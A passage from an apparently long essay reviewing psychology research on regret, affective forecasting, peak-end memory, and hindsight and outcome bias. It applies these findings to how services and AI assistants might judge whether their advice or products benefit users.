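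The consolation prize remains a plausible explanation for the conflict with the 2004 result. But Fernandez-Duque and Landers gave no one such a prize, so they could not test this explanation directly.

In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, Sevdalis and Harvey (2007) found that people who unexpectedly failed at a negotiation after making reasonably high offers felt less regret than they had predicted. According to *Regrettably, Humans Mispredict Their Emotions After Decision Making*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about the research, people who negotiated reasonably were also less prone to regret than those who had been greedy. This fits the idea that self-blame contributes to regret, because people who made a sensible offer have little to blame themselves for.

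In their other study, students predicted how they would feel about their coursework marks, which turned out to be higher on average than they had expected. The students overestimated how much they would rejoice and marginally underestimated their regret. Some may have regretted a good mark because they thought a little more work would have earned an even better one. The underestimate was small and followed good news, so it is weak evidence about how people react to harm. The overestimated rejoicing is more relevant here because it suggests that people who say in advance that they will be glad may also overestimate how glad they will be.

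Buchanan and colleagues found the more familiar pattern, in which people overestimate their regret, using the Monty Hall game. A player picks one of three doors, sees a losing door opened and decides whether to switch. People who predicted their regret about a bad result averaged 4.22 on the regret scale, while a separate group of 49 people, who made no predictions, averaged 3.52 after the result. Using a separate group was sensible because people who have made a prediction may later answer in a way that matches it. In a further experiment, the overestimate disappeared when participants focused on the thoughts involved in regret before predicting.

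People seem to overestimate their future regret more often than they underestimate it. The overestimate should be largest when a person can easily find someone else to blame or something to be pleased about, and people may underestimate their regret when neither is available.

### Prints, posters and the option to change one's mind

People may cope better than they expect, but Gilbert and Ebert argue that they usually try to change a bad outcome first, and change how they see it only when that fails. For example, they say that people on a boring date look for someone else to go out with, while people with a boring spouse tell themselves that the spouse has a heart of gold.

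To test this, they ran a photography course for Harvard undergraduates. Each student took pictures of things that mattered to them at Harvard, made two large prints, rated how much they preferred one to the other, and then gave one up. Some students could swap the print they had kept for the other one within a few days, while the rest had to make a final choice.

A few days later, students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other, than students who could still swap. If the option to swap had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100 (p = 0.03). Students who predicted their feelings expected the option to make no difference. Only one student wanted to swap, and the researchers left her out of the analysis. Students who could swap were no less pleased with their arrangement than the others, and said they had thought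 about the prints about as much.

The researchers asked again about a week later, when nobody could swap any more. The two groups still differed by a similar amount, although the evidence was slightly weaker (p = 0.06). A period of doubt seems able to leave people less satisfied even after it ends.

A simpler explanation for this result is that students making a final choice may have chosen more carefully, because they knew beforehand that they could not change their minds. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran another study with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and could take home either their third or fourth choice. The experimenter waited until each student had chosen before saying whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster higher than before, but students who could exchange it did not. Again, people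 who predicted their rankings did not foresee this effect.

When the researchers described the poster study to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather take part in the version that allowed exchanges, in which people ended up liking their poster less.

These were small experiments with low stakes. Only 29 students in the poster study reported how they felt after choosing, and the difference between the two groups barely reached conventional statistical significance. Gilbert and Ebert also accept that being able to change your mind is valuable when you don't know what you are getting and could make a dreadful mistake, as with a job or a place to live.

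### Does choosing something make people like it more?

The poster study belongs to a much older line of research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. Someone who picks one of two good options gives up the attractions of the other and accepts the faults of their own. They can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the chosen option is better than they thought, and the rejected one worse.

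In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm tested whether choosing something changes how much people like it, using what became known as the free-choice design. Women rated a set of household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the appliances again. The gap between the two appliances' ratings typically widened in favour of the chosen one. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that choosing had changed what people liked.

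In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Keith Chen and Jane Risen objected that the gap would widen even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imperfect and a choice provides further information about what someone preferred all along.

Suppose 100 women each rate a toaster and a radio 5, but these ratings are inaccurate. Half of the women actually like the toaster at 5.5 and the radio at 4.5, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each woman chooses the appliance she prefers, then rates both again. If the errors in the second ratings cancel out, the chosen appliances will average 5.5 and the rejected ones 4.5, even though no woman's liking for either appliance has changed.

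Chen and Risen proved that this happens under fairly general conditions, and found a widening gap in experiments where the choice could not have caused it. Ratings can be poor guides to choices. In the poster study, 22 of the 60 students picked the poster they had ranked fourth over the one they had ranked third.

The objection shows only that the original design can't separate a change in preference from a better measurement of the same preference, so choosing may still change what people like. It hardly weakens the poster study, because all the students chose under the same conditions, and chance then decided which of them could exchange their poster. Any improvement due to imperfect rankings should have been about equally large in both groups. The objection is stronger against the photography study. If students with a final choice chose more carefully, their choices would have matched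 their real preferences more closely, and the gap would have widened more in that group even without any coping.

### Asking before, afterwards and during a trial

When a service asks people in advance whether they would regret something, they often overestimate how much they would. For example, users of a budgeting assistant might predict that they would deeply regret following its advice and losing £200. The service can learn from this what they want to avoid, but the strength of their predicted regret is not a reliable measure of how bad the loss would be for them.

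Asking people afterwards avoids errors of prediction, but by then coping may have reduced their regret. A man who lost £200 might say six months later that he doesn't regret it, because it taught him to check things for himself, even though he is still £200 poorer. If another man loses the same amount and can't stop blaming himself, comparing their answers would mainly show how well each had coped.

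The poster and photography studies also suggest a problem with surveys during free trials. Suppose two groups get the same benefit from a language app. One group can cancel during the first month, and the other has paid for a year and can't get a refund. If people behave as they did with the posters, the trial users will keep looking for reasons to leave and will give the app lower ratings. The company might conclude that it should improve the trial, or that the annual plan serves people better, when the groups differ only in whether they can cancel. Waiting until the trial ends may not solve this, since the students' doubts about their photographs seemed to outlast the option to swap them. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same right to cancel.

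The company's cancellation figures would not be a reliable substitute. Gilbert and Ebert point out that shops can afford to accept returns because most dissatisfied customers never return anything. If the unhappiest trial users do cancel, a later survey of the remaining users will make the app look better than it was for everyone who tried it.

Later answers can also exaggerate harm. *The One That Got Away*, a set of studies published in *Psychological Science*, found that people were more likely to feel regret when they did not find out how a rejected option would have turned out than when they did. When people choose among many uncertain options, they have probably overrated the one they almost chose, and if they never see the result, nothing corrects their opinion of it. Someone who spends an evening on an app rarely learns how else the evening would have gone, so she may regret not reading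 a novel that she would have soon given up on.

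## Experiments on memory and hindsight

A woman who wishes she had read a novel instead of scrolling may be wrong about both activities. Her judgment depends on what she remembers of the evening and on what has happened since. Much of the research on memory uses pain, because people can agree more easily on which of two painful episodes was worse than on which of two evenings was better.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

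In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked people to hold a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. The extra 30 seconds still hurt, but distinctly less for most people. The researchers later asked participants which trial they would rather repeat, and a clear majority chose the long one.

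The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus another half a minute of pain, so anyone trying to minimise pain should have chosen the short one. The result fits two tendencies mentioned earlier. People give weight to an episode's most intense moment and its end (peak-end memory), and they disregard its length (duration neglect). Both trials were about equally painful at their worst, but the long one ended more gently.

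Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996), in *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments*, looked for the same pattern in 154 patients having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube) and 133 having lithotripsy (shock waves that break up kidney stones). Patients reported their pain during the procedure and judged the total pain afterwards. Their later judgements closely followed the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes, but they didn't remember long procedures as particularly bad.

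In a later trial, reported in *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients didn't know which version they were having, and doctors didn't open the envelope with the instructions until the final stage. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute, and rated the total discomfort after the drugs had worn off.

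| | Normal ending | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort, out of 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |

The gentler ending made patients remember the procedure as less bad, though only modestly. The gentler procedures took less than a minute longer on average, and multiplying average pain by length gives a total of about 97 for that group and 99 for the other, so the two groups suffered about equally overall. Unlike the cold-water experiment, this trial therefore doesn't clearly show people remembering a more painful experience as less painful.

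Patients' memories in the trial also seem to have been more accurate than peak-end memory alone would suggest. Remembered discomfort had a correlation of 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with the pain at the end. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.) The correlation with length was only 0.10, and it was 0.01 among patients who had no anaesthetic, so the drugs probably don't explain why length mattered so little. Patients seem to have remembered fairly well how intense the pain was, but hardly took into account how long it lasted.

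### An hour on two video feeds

Pleasant experiences can raise the same problem. Suppose a man spends an hour on video feed A and another hour on feed B, and rates how he feels during each ten-minute block on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 10 (wonderful).

| | Ratings | Total | Peak | End | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Feed B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8, 6 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

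He enjoyed feed A more in total, but if he remembers each hour by its peak and its end, he will say that feed B was better. Making feed A longer wouldn't change his answer. Three more blocks rated 6 before the final 2 would raise its total to 50, but the average of its peak and end would still be 4.

Real memories probably also reflect the average of the whole hour, as the colonoscopy patients' did. That average is 5.33 for feed A and 4.33 for feed B. If his memory gives a weight of w to the peak-end score and the remaining weight to the hour's average, he remembers the feeds as

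A = 4w + 5.33(1 − w)

B = 7w + 4.33(1 − w)

Feed B ranks above feed A whenever w is more than a quarter. In this example, a fairly weak bias is enough to reverse the order, although a stronger one would be needed if feed A had been much more enjoyable.

A company that surveyed its users the next day might therefore replace feed A with feed B. It could also get more favorable answers about feed A by moving its best videos to the end.

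Asking for a rating as soon as the hour ends may not solve this, because users would still be judging the whole session from memory, with the last few minutes fresh in their minds. To discover that feed A gave more pleasure, the company would have to ask users how they feel several times during the hour, which would annoy many of them and might change how they feel.

### Holidays that improve afterwards

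In *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997) followed people through three longer and more ordinary experiences: a tour of Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour of California. In all three studies, people expected the event to be better than they found it at the time, and later remembered it as better than it had been. The researchers called this the "rosy view".

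According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Vacation*, only 5% of the cyclists expected to be disappointed, but 61% said during the trip that they were. As little as a week later, only 11% remembered having been disappointed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that distractions, disappointments and a less favourable view of themselves spoil people's enjoyment at the time, but that these effects fade within days.

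Some of that change could be reasonable. A cyclist who was disappointed by a wet day may later decide that one wet day in three weeks doesn't matter much. But if he tells a researcher that he was never disappointed, he has forgotten how he felt.

Memory can also make a good experience seem bad. The psychologist Ed Diener told the Association for Psychological Science about a holiday in Cancún during which a hotel employee climbed in through a seventh-floor window while Diener's wife was coming out of the shower. He thought that probably 99% of the holiday's moments had been pleasant, but he never wanted to go back.

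### Wanting to do it again

Diener's reaction suggests that people decide whether to repeat an experience based on how they remember it. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, tested this with 41 students going away for an average of eight days. About two weeks before the break, the students predicted how much they would enjoy it. During the break, handheld computers prompted them seven times a day to report how they felt. They recalled their enjoyment a few days after getting back and again four weeks after the break. About a week after that, the researchers asked whether they would take the same trip again, knowing what they now knew.

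The students predicted and remembered both more enjoyment and stronger negative feelings than they reported during the trip, so their memories weren't entirely rosy. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people overlook the uneventful stretches between the best and worst moments, which makes the whole trip seem more intense than it was.

Students who had enjoyed the trip more at the time were more likely to want to repeat it. But when the researchers analysed predicted, momentary and remembered enjoyment together, only remembered enjoyment predicted who wanted to go again. Momentary enjoyment seemed to matter only through its influence on memory. The study was small and could have missed a modest direct effect of momentary enjoyment, and the students only said what they would like to do. Still, the result is striking because the momentary scores, which averaged dozens of reports, were statistically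 much more reliable than the memory scores.

Remembered enjoyment is the better guide to what people want to do next, but that doesn't make it the better measure of benefit. People who choose from memory will want to repeat whatever they remember fondly, whether or not the memory is accurate. Wirtz and colleagues think their results make it likely that people often choose things that don't give them the most enjoyment.

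This matters for companies that use return visits to check their surveys. The man in the example would tell the company that he preferred feed B, and he would go back to it the next evening. Both his answer and his return would come from the same memory, though the company might count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

Memories also predict people's wishes differently across cultural groups. In *What Constitutes a Good Life?*, Wirtz, Chiu and colleagues found that remembered good feelings, but not remembered bad ones, predicted whether European Americans wanted to repeat a recent holiday, while Asian Americans showed a different pattern. So two people with identical memories of a trip could disagree about whether to go again because they care about different parts of it.

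The colonoscopy trial tracked whether patients had another colonoscopy over a median of 5.3 years. Of those who ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% had another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The pain patients reported during the procedure didn't reliably predict who returned. Changing the ending had less effect than the researchers had hoped. Of the patients given the gentler ending, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found.

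A less accurate memory may have been good for some of these patients. Colonoscopies can find cancer early, so someone who remembers the procedure as milder than it was and comes back for another may live longer. With a video feed that keeps people up at night, remembering it as better than it was would harm them by bringing them back. How often people return is therefore weak evidence of benefit until we know what they are returning to.

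### Judging advice after the result is known

Knowing how things turned out makes it harder to remember how uncertain they once seemed. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several possible outcomes had been. He told some groups that one of the outcomes had occurred, naming a different outcome to each group. Compared with people who were told no outcome, each group tended to think its own outcome had been more likely. This happened even when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing the result.

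Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. It also affects people's memories of their own predictions. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) explain in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?* that people who estimate how likely something is and then learn the answer tend to remember their estimate as closer to that answer than it was.

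Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge medical decisions and gambles. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that could relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. Participants knew everything the doctor knew, including the risk of death, and whether the operation succeeded. They rated the same decision as better when the patient survived. When asked, participants tended to say that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but their ratings showed the bias anyway.

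People can show outcome bias even when they can see the correct odds, whereas hindsight bias changes what they think the odds were.

Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks, and she asks an AI assistant whether to repair it for £120 or buy a new one for £300. The repair has an 80% chance of working. If it fails, she will have to buy the new machine as well. The expected cost of trying the repair is

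£120 + (0.2 × £300) = £180

so the assistant recommends it. The repair fails, and she ends up paying £420.

A week later, the assistant's developer asks her, "Was this recommendation worth it?" If she says no, she is right about the benefit, because following the advice left her £120 worse off than buying a new machine immediately. But the developer may take her answer to mean that the advice was bad, and asking her about its quality instead may not help. With hindsight, she may feel that such an old machine was obviously finished and that the repair never had more than a 30% chance of working. That would have made it a bad bet, since it was worth trying only if the chance was above 40%. Or she may remember the 80% figure and still rate the advice poorly because the repair failed.

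These answers can lead a service to give worse advice. If 1,000 people get the same recommendation, about 800 save £180 each and 200 lose £120 each, for an average saving of £120. If everyone answers according to their own result, 80% endorse the advice. If the assistant instead tells everyone to buy a new machine, they all get one that works, and hardly any learn that the repair would probably have worked too. Nearly all might endorse that advice, even though it costs them £120 more on average.

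Good luck can make bad advice look good in the same way. Someone who bets their savings on a horse at a chatbot's suggestion and wins may be delighted with the recommendation.

Over many similar cases, the developer can avoid the problem by comparing what people in each group actually spent. For a single piece of advice, someone who doesn't know the result could read the original conversation and judge whether the recommendation made sense. Hindsight feedback in AI training, in which people rate an answer after seeing its results, needs similar care because the results may have been largely luck.

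### Forgetting what one expected

Meyvis and colleagues found that people also misremember how they had expected an experience to feel. This makes it harder for them to correct some of their mistakes by comparing the experience with what they expected.

Before the 2005 Super Bowl, researchers asked students how happy they would be in general five days after the game if their team lost. The 19 fans of the losing team who cared about the game predicted an average of 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 7. Five days after the loss, their happiness averaged 4.89. They remembered predicting an average of 4.47, which made their error seem about half as large as it was.

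The same thing happened to 73 supporters of John McCain after he lost the 2008 presidential election. On a scale from 1 to 9, they had on average predicted their feelings about the result at 1.89, rated their actual feelings at 2.73, and remembered predicting 2.44. The order in which they reported their current feelings and recalled the prediction made no difference, so they weren't simply trying to match an answer they had just given.

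Current mood seems to partly shape how people remember their expectations. In June 2008, the researchers asked 52 students to recall how happy they had expected to be if Barack Obama won the Democratic nomination. Students who listened to a sombre piece by Mahler while answering recalled less optimistic expectations (an average of 5.54 on a scale from 1 to 9) than students who listened to cheerful Mozart (6.75). The difference barely reached conventional statistical significance. But if background music can change what people remember expecting, their answers to a survey question like "Was it as good as you expected?" may partly reflect how they feel while answering.

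A study with jellybeans tested whether this stops people from learning. Students predicted how much they would enjoy a middling flavour if they ate it after their favourite or after their least favourite. They expected the earlier jellybean to matter much more than it did. Their two predictions differed by an average of 34.5 millimetres on a line, but when they ate the jellybeans about a month later, their ratings differed by 8.9 millimetres.

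The researchers then showed some of the students their original jellybean predictions and asked all of them to make similar predictions about ice cream. Those who saw their original predictions made the gap 31.8 points smaller this time, while the others reduced theirs by only 11.9 points. Students who weren't reminded remembered predicting a gap for jellybeans about as small as the one they experienced, so they had little reason to think they had been wrong.

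A similar mistake could keep someone using an app that repeatedly disappoints her. If she opens it each evening expecting to feel much better, feels about the same afterwards, and then remembers having expected very little, she won't notice that it keeps falling short of her expectations. The service could help by asking what she expects before she starts and showing her the answer later. The jellybean study suggests that this might work, although small predictions about sweets are very different from a nightly habit.

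### Why a later judgement may still be right

An experience can matter for reasons that momentary feelings leave out, so these experiments don't show that people should ignore what they think later. Suppose a man spends a month visiting his dying father in hospital. If he rated his feelings every hour, most of the ratings would be very low. A year later he can still be glad he went, even if he remembers exactly how bad it felt.

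In *Vacation*, the economist George Loewenstein makes a similar point about a trip to the Grand Canyon that includes a wonderful view, a delayed flight and lost luggage. He thinks whether the trip was good depends on how one weighs these things, and asks, "How do you value being changed in some way as a person?" Adding up momentary ratings is also a way of weighing them, because it gives every minute the same weight and counts only how the minute felt.

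It can also be reasonable to approve later of effort that was unpleasant at the time. Someone learning the violin may dislike most of her practice but be glad of it once she can play. A hedonist can account for some of this by including her feelings over the following years, so that the pleasure of playing offsets the tedium of practising. On a desire theory or an objective list theory, being able to play may benefit her beyond any pleasure it brings.

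The memory of an experience can be part of its benefit. An article in The Psychologist asks whether it matters what a holiday was really like if people look forward to it and remember it happily. For a hedonist, the holiday itself still matters, but so do the anticipation and the memories. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people may go on holiday partly because they will enjoy the anticipation and memories for longer than the holiday itself. This is a good reason to think that a difficult trip benefited someone who talks about it for the rest of his life, but a much weaker reason to think that he benefited from an hour of videos he forgets within days.

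It can be hard to tell whether someone has weighed an experience differently or forgotten what it was like. Loewenstein, a former mountain climber, says that climbers return to the mountains partly because they can't remember how the cold, hunger and fear felt. They know they were miserable, but knowing this doesn't deter them. Another explanation is that they remember the misery well enough and think the summit was worth it.

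One could show a climber the diary he kept in his tent and ask him again. If he changes his mind, his first answer probably depended on forgetting. If he doesn't, that is some evidence, though not proof, that he has other reasons. Wirtz and colleagues report that people in the cold-water experiment still preferred to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The extra thirty seconds in cold water had no deeper meaning for them to discover. Some of them may have sincerely cared about the trial ending less painfully, but it seems more likely that their memory influenced them more than the explanation did.

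### Choosing between the measures

Momentary ratings are the better guide when something matters mainly for how it feels and has few later effects. For example, the choice between the two video feeds should be based on these ratings if neither feed affects the man's sleep or what he does the next day. If either feed does, the ratings need to continue until those effects end.

A later judgement is better than one made during the experience if the important effects take time to appear, or if people do something for reasons other than enjoying it. For example, a student's feelings during grammar exercises are a poor measure of a language course. The later judgement is more useful if it mentions specific effects, because a cheerful final lesson could lead a student to say "it was a great course" but not "I can talk to my mother-in-law now".

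Of these measures, remembered enjoyment best predicts whether people will want to do something again. That makes it useful to a hospital that needs patients to come back, and to anyone trying to understand why people keep doing things they don't much enjoy.

Neither kind of rating is a good way to judge whether advice was sensible at the time. That depends on what the adviser could have known then, which is in the record of the conversation.

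## Experiments on regret as a signal for learning

A user who regrets following advice may be wrong to think the advice was bad, but her regret can still change what she does later. Many psychologists think regret is useful because it has this effect. If they are right, a user who reports regret may choose better next time, and a service that counts her answer only as a sign of harm will misread it.

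### Why regret might help people choose better

Regret comes with thoughts like "if only I had trained harder", which psychologists call counterfactual. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* describes Kai Epstude and Neal Roese's proposal that such thoughts can improve performance in two ways. First, a runner who blames her training for a lost race has found something specific to change, and may decide to change it. Second, the thought may make her more motivated in general, or more willing to consider other approaches. The first effect has good experimental support.

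Zeelenberg and Pieters take a similar view of emotions, which they sum up as "feeling is for doing". In their account, regret makes people want a second chance.

According to *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning*, imagining a better outcome tends to help when a similar situation can recur and people believe they could do better in it, but not when improvement is impossible. Regret about how one prepared a tax return should therefore be more useful than regret about a wedding speech, because tax returns are due every year.

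In *The use of crying over spilled milk*, Zeelenberg (1999) argues that it isn't rational to let past regret influence a decision, because decisions should depend only on future outcomes. He still thinks doing so can be functional, since it may help people learn more from their mistakes. Whether they learn the right thing depends on how well the last result predicts the next one.

### Gambles with and without feedback

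Camille and colleagues (2004) studied regret by asking people to choose between gambles. Participants sometimes saw only the result of the gamble they chose (partial feedback) and sometimes also saw what the rejected gamble would have paid (full feedback). *Cerebellar damage impairs the self-rating of regret feeling in a gambling task* describes a similar task in which partial feedback led to joy or disappointment, depending on whether the chosen gamble paid its better or worse amount. Participants generally felt regret only when they learned that the other gamble would have paid more.

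Some participants in the 2004 study had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. According to Zeelenberg and Pieters, these patients did not seem to feel regret when their choices went badly. They also didn't seem to consider possible regret before choosing, and relied only on the expected value of each gamble. Participants without brain damage showed the effects of regret in both their emotion ratings and their choices.

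*Once bitten, twice shy* (Marcatto, Cosulich and Ferrante, 2015) cites findings that patients with this damage, who consider only expected value, do worse than other people when they gamble repeatedly, because they can't learn from how earlier results made them feel.

Coricelli and colleagues (2005) used brain imaging to study regret in a gambling task. They measured it as

regret = what the better option would have paid − what the chosen option paid

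so someone who won £5 and learned that the other gamble would have paid £50 had a regret of £45. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review, reports that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and two other regions rose with this difference. Part of the orbitofrontal cortex was also more active when people anticipated regret. Coricelli and colleagues argue that regret makes people less inclined to choose the same option again, and prompts them to work out what to change.

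*Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* provides stronger evidence that this region helps to cause regret. In the experiment, electrically stimulating the left orbitofrontal cortex altered people's regret. None of these studies shows that people's regret is an accurate guide to their mistakes.

People also make choices that keep them from finding out what they missed. In an experiment that Zeelenberg describes, participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble that were about equally attractive. All of them knew that they would see the result of the gamble they chose. Some knew that they would also see the safer gamble's result regardless of their choice, and most of them chose the safer gamble. Participants who knew that they would see the riskier gamble's result regardless chose the riskier one more often. These choices meant that they didn't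 see the result of the gamble they had turned down.

Low regret can mean that people chose well, or only that they never saw the alternative, as users of a recommender system usually don't. People can still regret passing up an option whose result they never saw, but they learn little from an imagined result about what to choose next time.

### Children choosing between two boxes

O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney (2014), in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, looked for a link between regret and learning in children who were just becoming able to feel regret. Each child chose one of two coloured boxes and won a token, which counted towards stickers. The experimenter then took ten tokens out of the other box, and the child used an arrow to show whether this made them feel happier, sadder or the same. Each child also played a round in which both boxes held one token. The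 researchers counted children as feeling regret if seeing the other prize made them sadder in the ten-token round but not in the one-token round.

The next day, the children faced the same choices, with the same prizes in the same boxes. They could keep their old box for free or pay one token to switch. It made sense to switch only when the other box held ten tokens.

In the first experiment, 6 of the 26 five-year-olds felt regret, and only one switched sensibly. Among the 24 nine-year-olds, 23 felt regret and 19 switched sensibly. But older children are better at many things, so the researchers ran two more experiments with children aged six and seven. Across these two experiments, 64 of the 99 children who felt regret switched sensibly (65%), compared with 28 of the 84 who didn't (33%). Age differences did not explain the link, nor did vocabulary in the experiment that measured it.

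Children of this age don't yet seem able to anticipate regret, so those who switched were probably using what they had felt the day before.

In the final experiment, the researchers asked 60 children how many tokens each box held before letting them choose again. Nearly all of them remembered, whether or not they had felt regret. The question also made the two groups' choices much more alike:

| | Felt regret and switched to the ten tokens | Felt no regret and switched to the ten tokens |
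|---|---|---|
| Two earlier experiments, no memory question | 90 of 99 (91%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Final experiment, with memory question | 35 of 36 (97%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |

O'Connor and colleagues suggest that children who felt regret recalled the earlier result without prompting, while the others needed a reminder. They describe the link as an association, since they couldn't randomly assign children to feel regret. If their explanation is right, a service could help users who feel no regret by showing them how their last attempt turned out.

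The children's first choice was a pure guess, so they made no avoidable mistake. Regret was associated with better choices because the prizes stayed in the same boxes overnight.

### Learning the wrong lesson from bad luck

Marcatto and colleagues tested what happens when the last result doesn't help predict the next one. They had 105 students play a rigged game of Blackjack, in which players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. Every student reached 18 and had to decide whether to take another card. In an ordinary pack, ten of the thirteen card values would take a player on 18 over 21, so stopping is sensible. Ninety students stopped.

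The students all lost, because the dealer had 19. The computer then showed half of them that the next card was a 2, which would have won them the game. The other half saw an 8, which would have made them lose anyway. In a second round, everyone reached 18 again with different cards. This time 20 of the 45 students who had missed a win took another card (44%), compared with 11 of the other 45 (24%). The difference only just reached statistical significance, but students who reported more regret were more likely to take the card.

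This is related to outcome bias, except that the unlucky result affected people's next decision as well as their opinion of the last one.

Regret might have made the students generally more afraid of future regret, or it might have put them off stopping in particular. To find out which, the researchers had another group play Blackjack and then a different game. It used ten face-down cards, and players won €0.50 for each red queen they turned over but lost everything if they found the single black queen. Someone who plans to turn over k cards has an expected win of

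€0.50 × k × (10 − k) ÷ 10

which is highest at five cards (€1.25) and falls to €0.80 at eight. Students who were afraid of regret should have stopped early. But those who had just regretted stopping in Blackjack turned over an average of 7.0 cards, compared with 6.2 among students who would have lost at Blackjack anyway and 6.0 among students who hadn't played it. More than half of the regretful students (14 of 25) kept going until they lost everything, compared with 5 of 25 in each of the other groups.

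Other experiments show people learning too much from a single result. Zeelenberg describes a bargaining game in which players offered a stranger a share of 100 guilders and then learned how much less the stranger would have accepted. Players who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret than those who had offered 2 too much, and they offered less in the next round, although they were now facing a different person. Marcatto and colleagues review a study in which people chose the broker with the better success rate. When that broker failed, they were less willing to choose her again, even though she still had the better record.

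An AI assistant that gives good advice under uncertainty will have users in the same position. The woman whose washing machine repair failed may ignore the assistant next time, when a repair would probably work. She would then have regretted the advice, changed her behaviour, and been worse off for the change.

### What people think of their own regrets

People often speak well of regret. In *Praise for Regret*, Saffrey, Summerville and Roese (2008) asked 45 members of the public to rate their agreement with statements about various emotions, such as that the emotion "keeps me from making the same mistakes again" or "is pointless and unproductive". On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 4.62 for favourable statements about regret and 3.51 for unfavourable ones. For eight other negative emotions, including anger, guilt and jealousy, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.96 and 3.85.

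In a second study, 54 students rated twelve negative emotions on five possible benefits, and regret had the highest average on all five. Its highest rating (5.94) was for stopping people from repeating mistakes or doing dangerous things. Guilt scored lower than regret on each benefit, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance.

These studies measured people's beliefs about regret, and those beliefs could be wrong. Saffrey and colleagues suggest that people may praise regret as a way of coping with it. They also found that students rated themselves as more prone to regret than a close friend (5.07 compared with 4.31), perhaps because they saw it as a good quality. Another possible explanation is that people notice their own feelings more than other people's.

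Someone who says in a survey that she regrets an evening spent on an app may be complaining about the app or reporting that she has learned something. A follow-up question about what she would do differently could help distinguish the two.

### Regret that keeps coming back

Regret is less likely to be useful when someone goes over the same mistake again and again. Roese, Epstude and colleagues (2009), in *Repetitive Regret, Depression, and Anxiety*, surveyed 370 American adults by telephone. People who reported more regret reported more general distress (a correlation of 0.44), more loss of pleasure in life (0.41) and more physical symptoms of anxiety (0.30). The link with general distress was especially strong among people who tended to have the same thoughts repeatedly, but repetitive thinking made no clear difference to the other two links.

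Only about a fifth of the eligible people took part. A single survey also can't show whether regret makes people distressed or distressed people regret more, and both may happen. Zeelenberg and Pieters cite a study in which people who thought about missed opportunities were more depressed and anxious than people who didn't, but were also more likely to imagine making changes in their lives.

Regretting one decision may be quite different from being a regretful person. *Anxiety, depression, and regret of donation in living kidney donors* reports that 16 of 749 donors regretted giving a kidney, and that regret had almost no correlation with anxiety (0.05) or depression (0.02). But because so few donors regretted their decision, the study could easily have missed a link.

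### Reading regret together with later behaviour

Regret can lead to better choices, as it seemed to for the children with the boxes, or to worse ones, as it did for the Blackjack players. A service therefore has to check what people did after they regretted something.

Suppose a student uses an AI tutor for four weeks and takes a test each week. In the first week, she has the tutor do her exercises and scores 10 points lower than she would have without it. She regrets this, asks only for hints from then on, and scores 10 points higher each week than she would have without the tutor. Her classmate has the tutor do his exercises every week, loses 10 points each time and never thinks about it.

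| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total | Regrets how they used the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | −10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +20 | Yes |
| Classmate | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −40 | No |

A survey at the end of the month would find one person with a regret, and she is the one who benefited. If the developer tried only to reduce the number of regrets, it would have no reason to help the classmate.

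The developer could see from the tutor's records that the student switched from answers to hints after the first test, which suggests that her regret was part of learning to use the tutor well. The developer would still need to know how she did afterwards. If she had given up on the tutor after the first week, the records would also show regret followed by a change, but she would have finished 10 points down instead of 20 points up.

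## Surveys of what people regret in their lives

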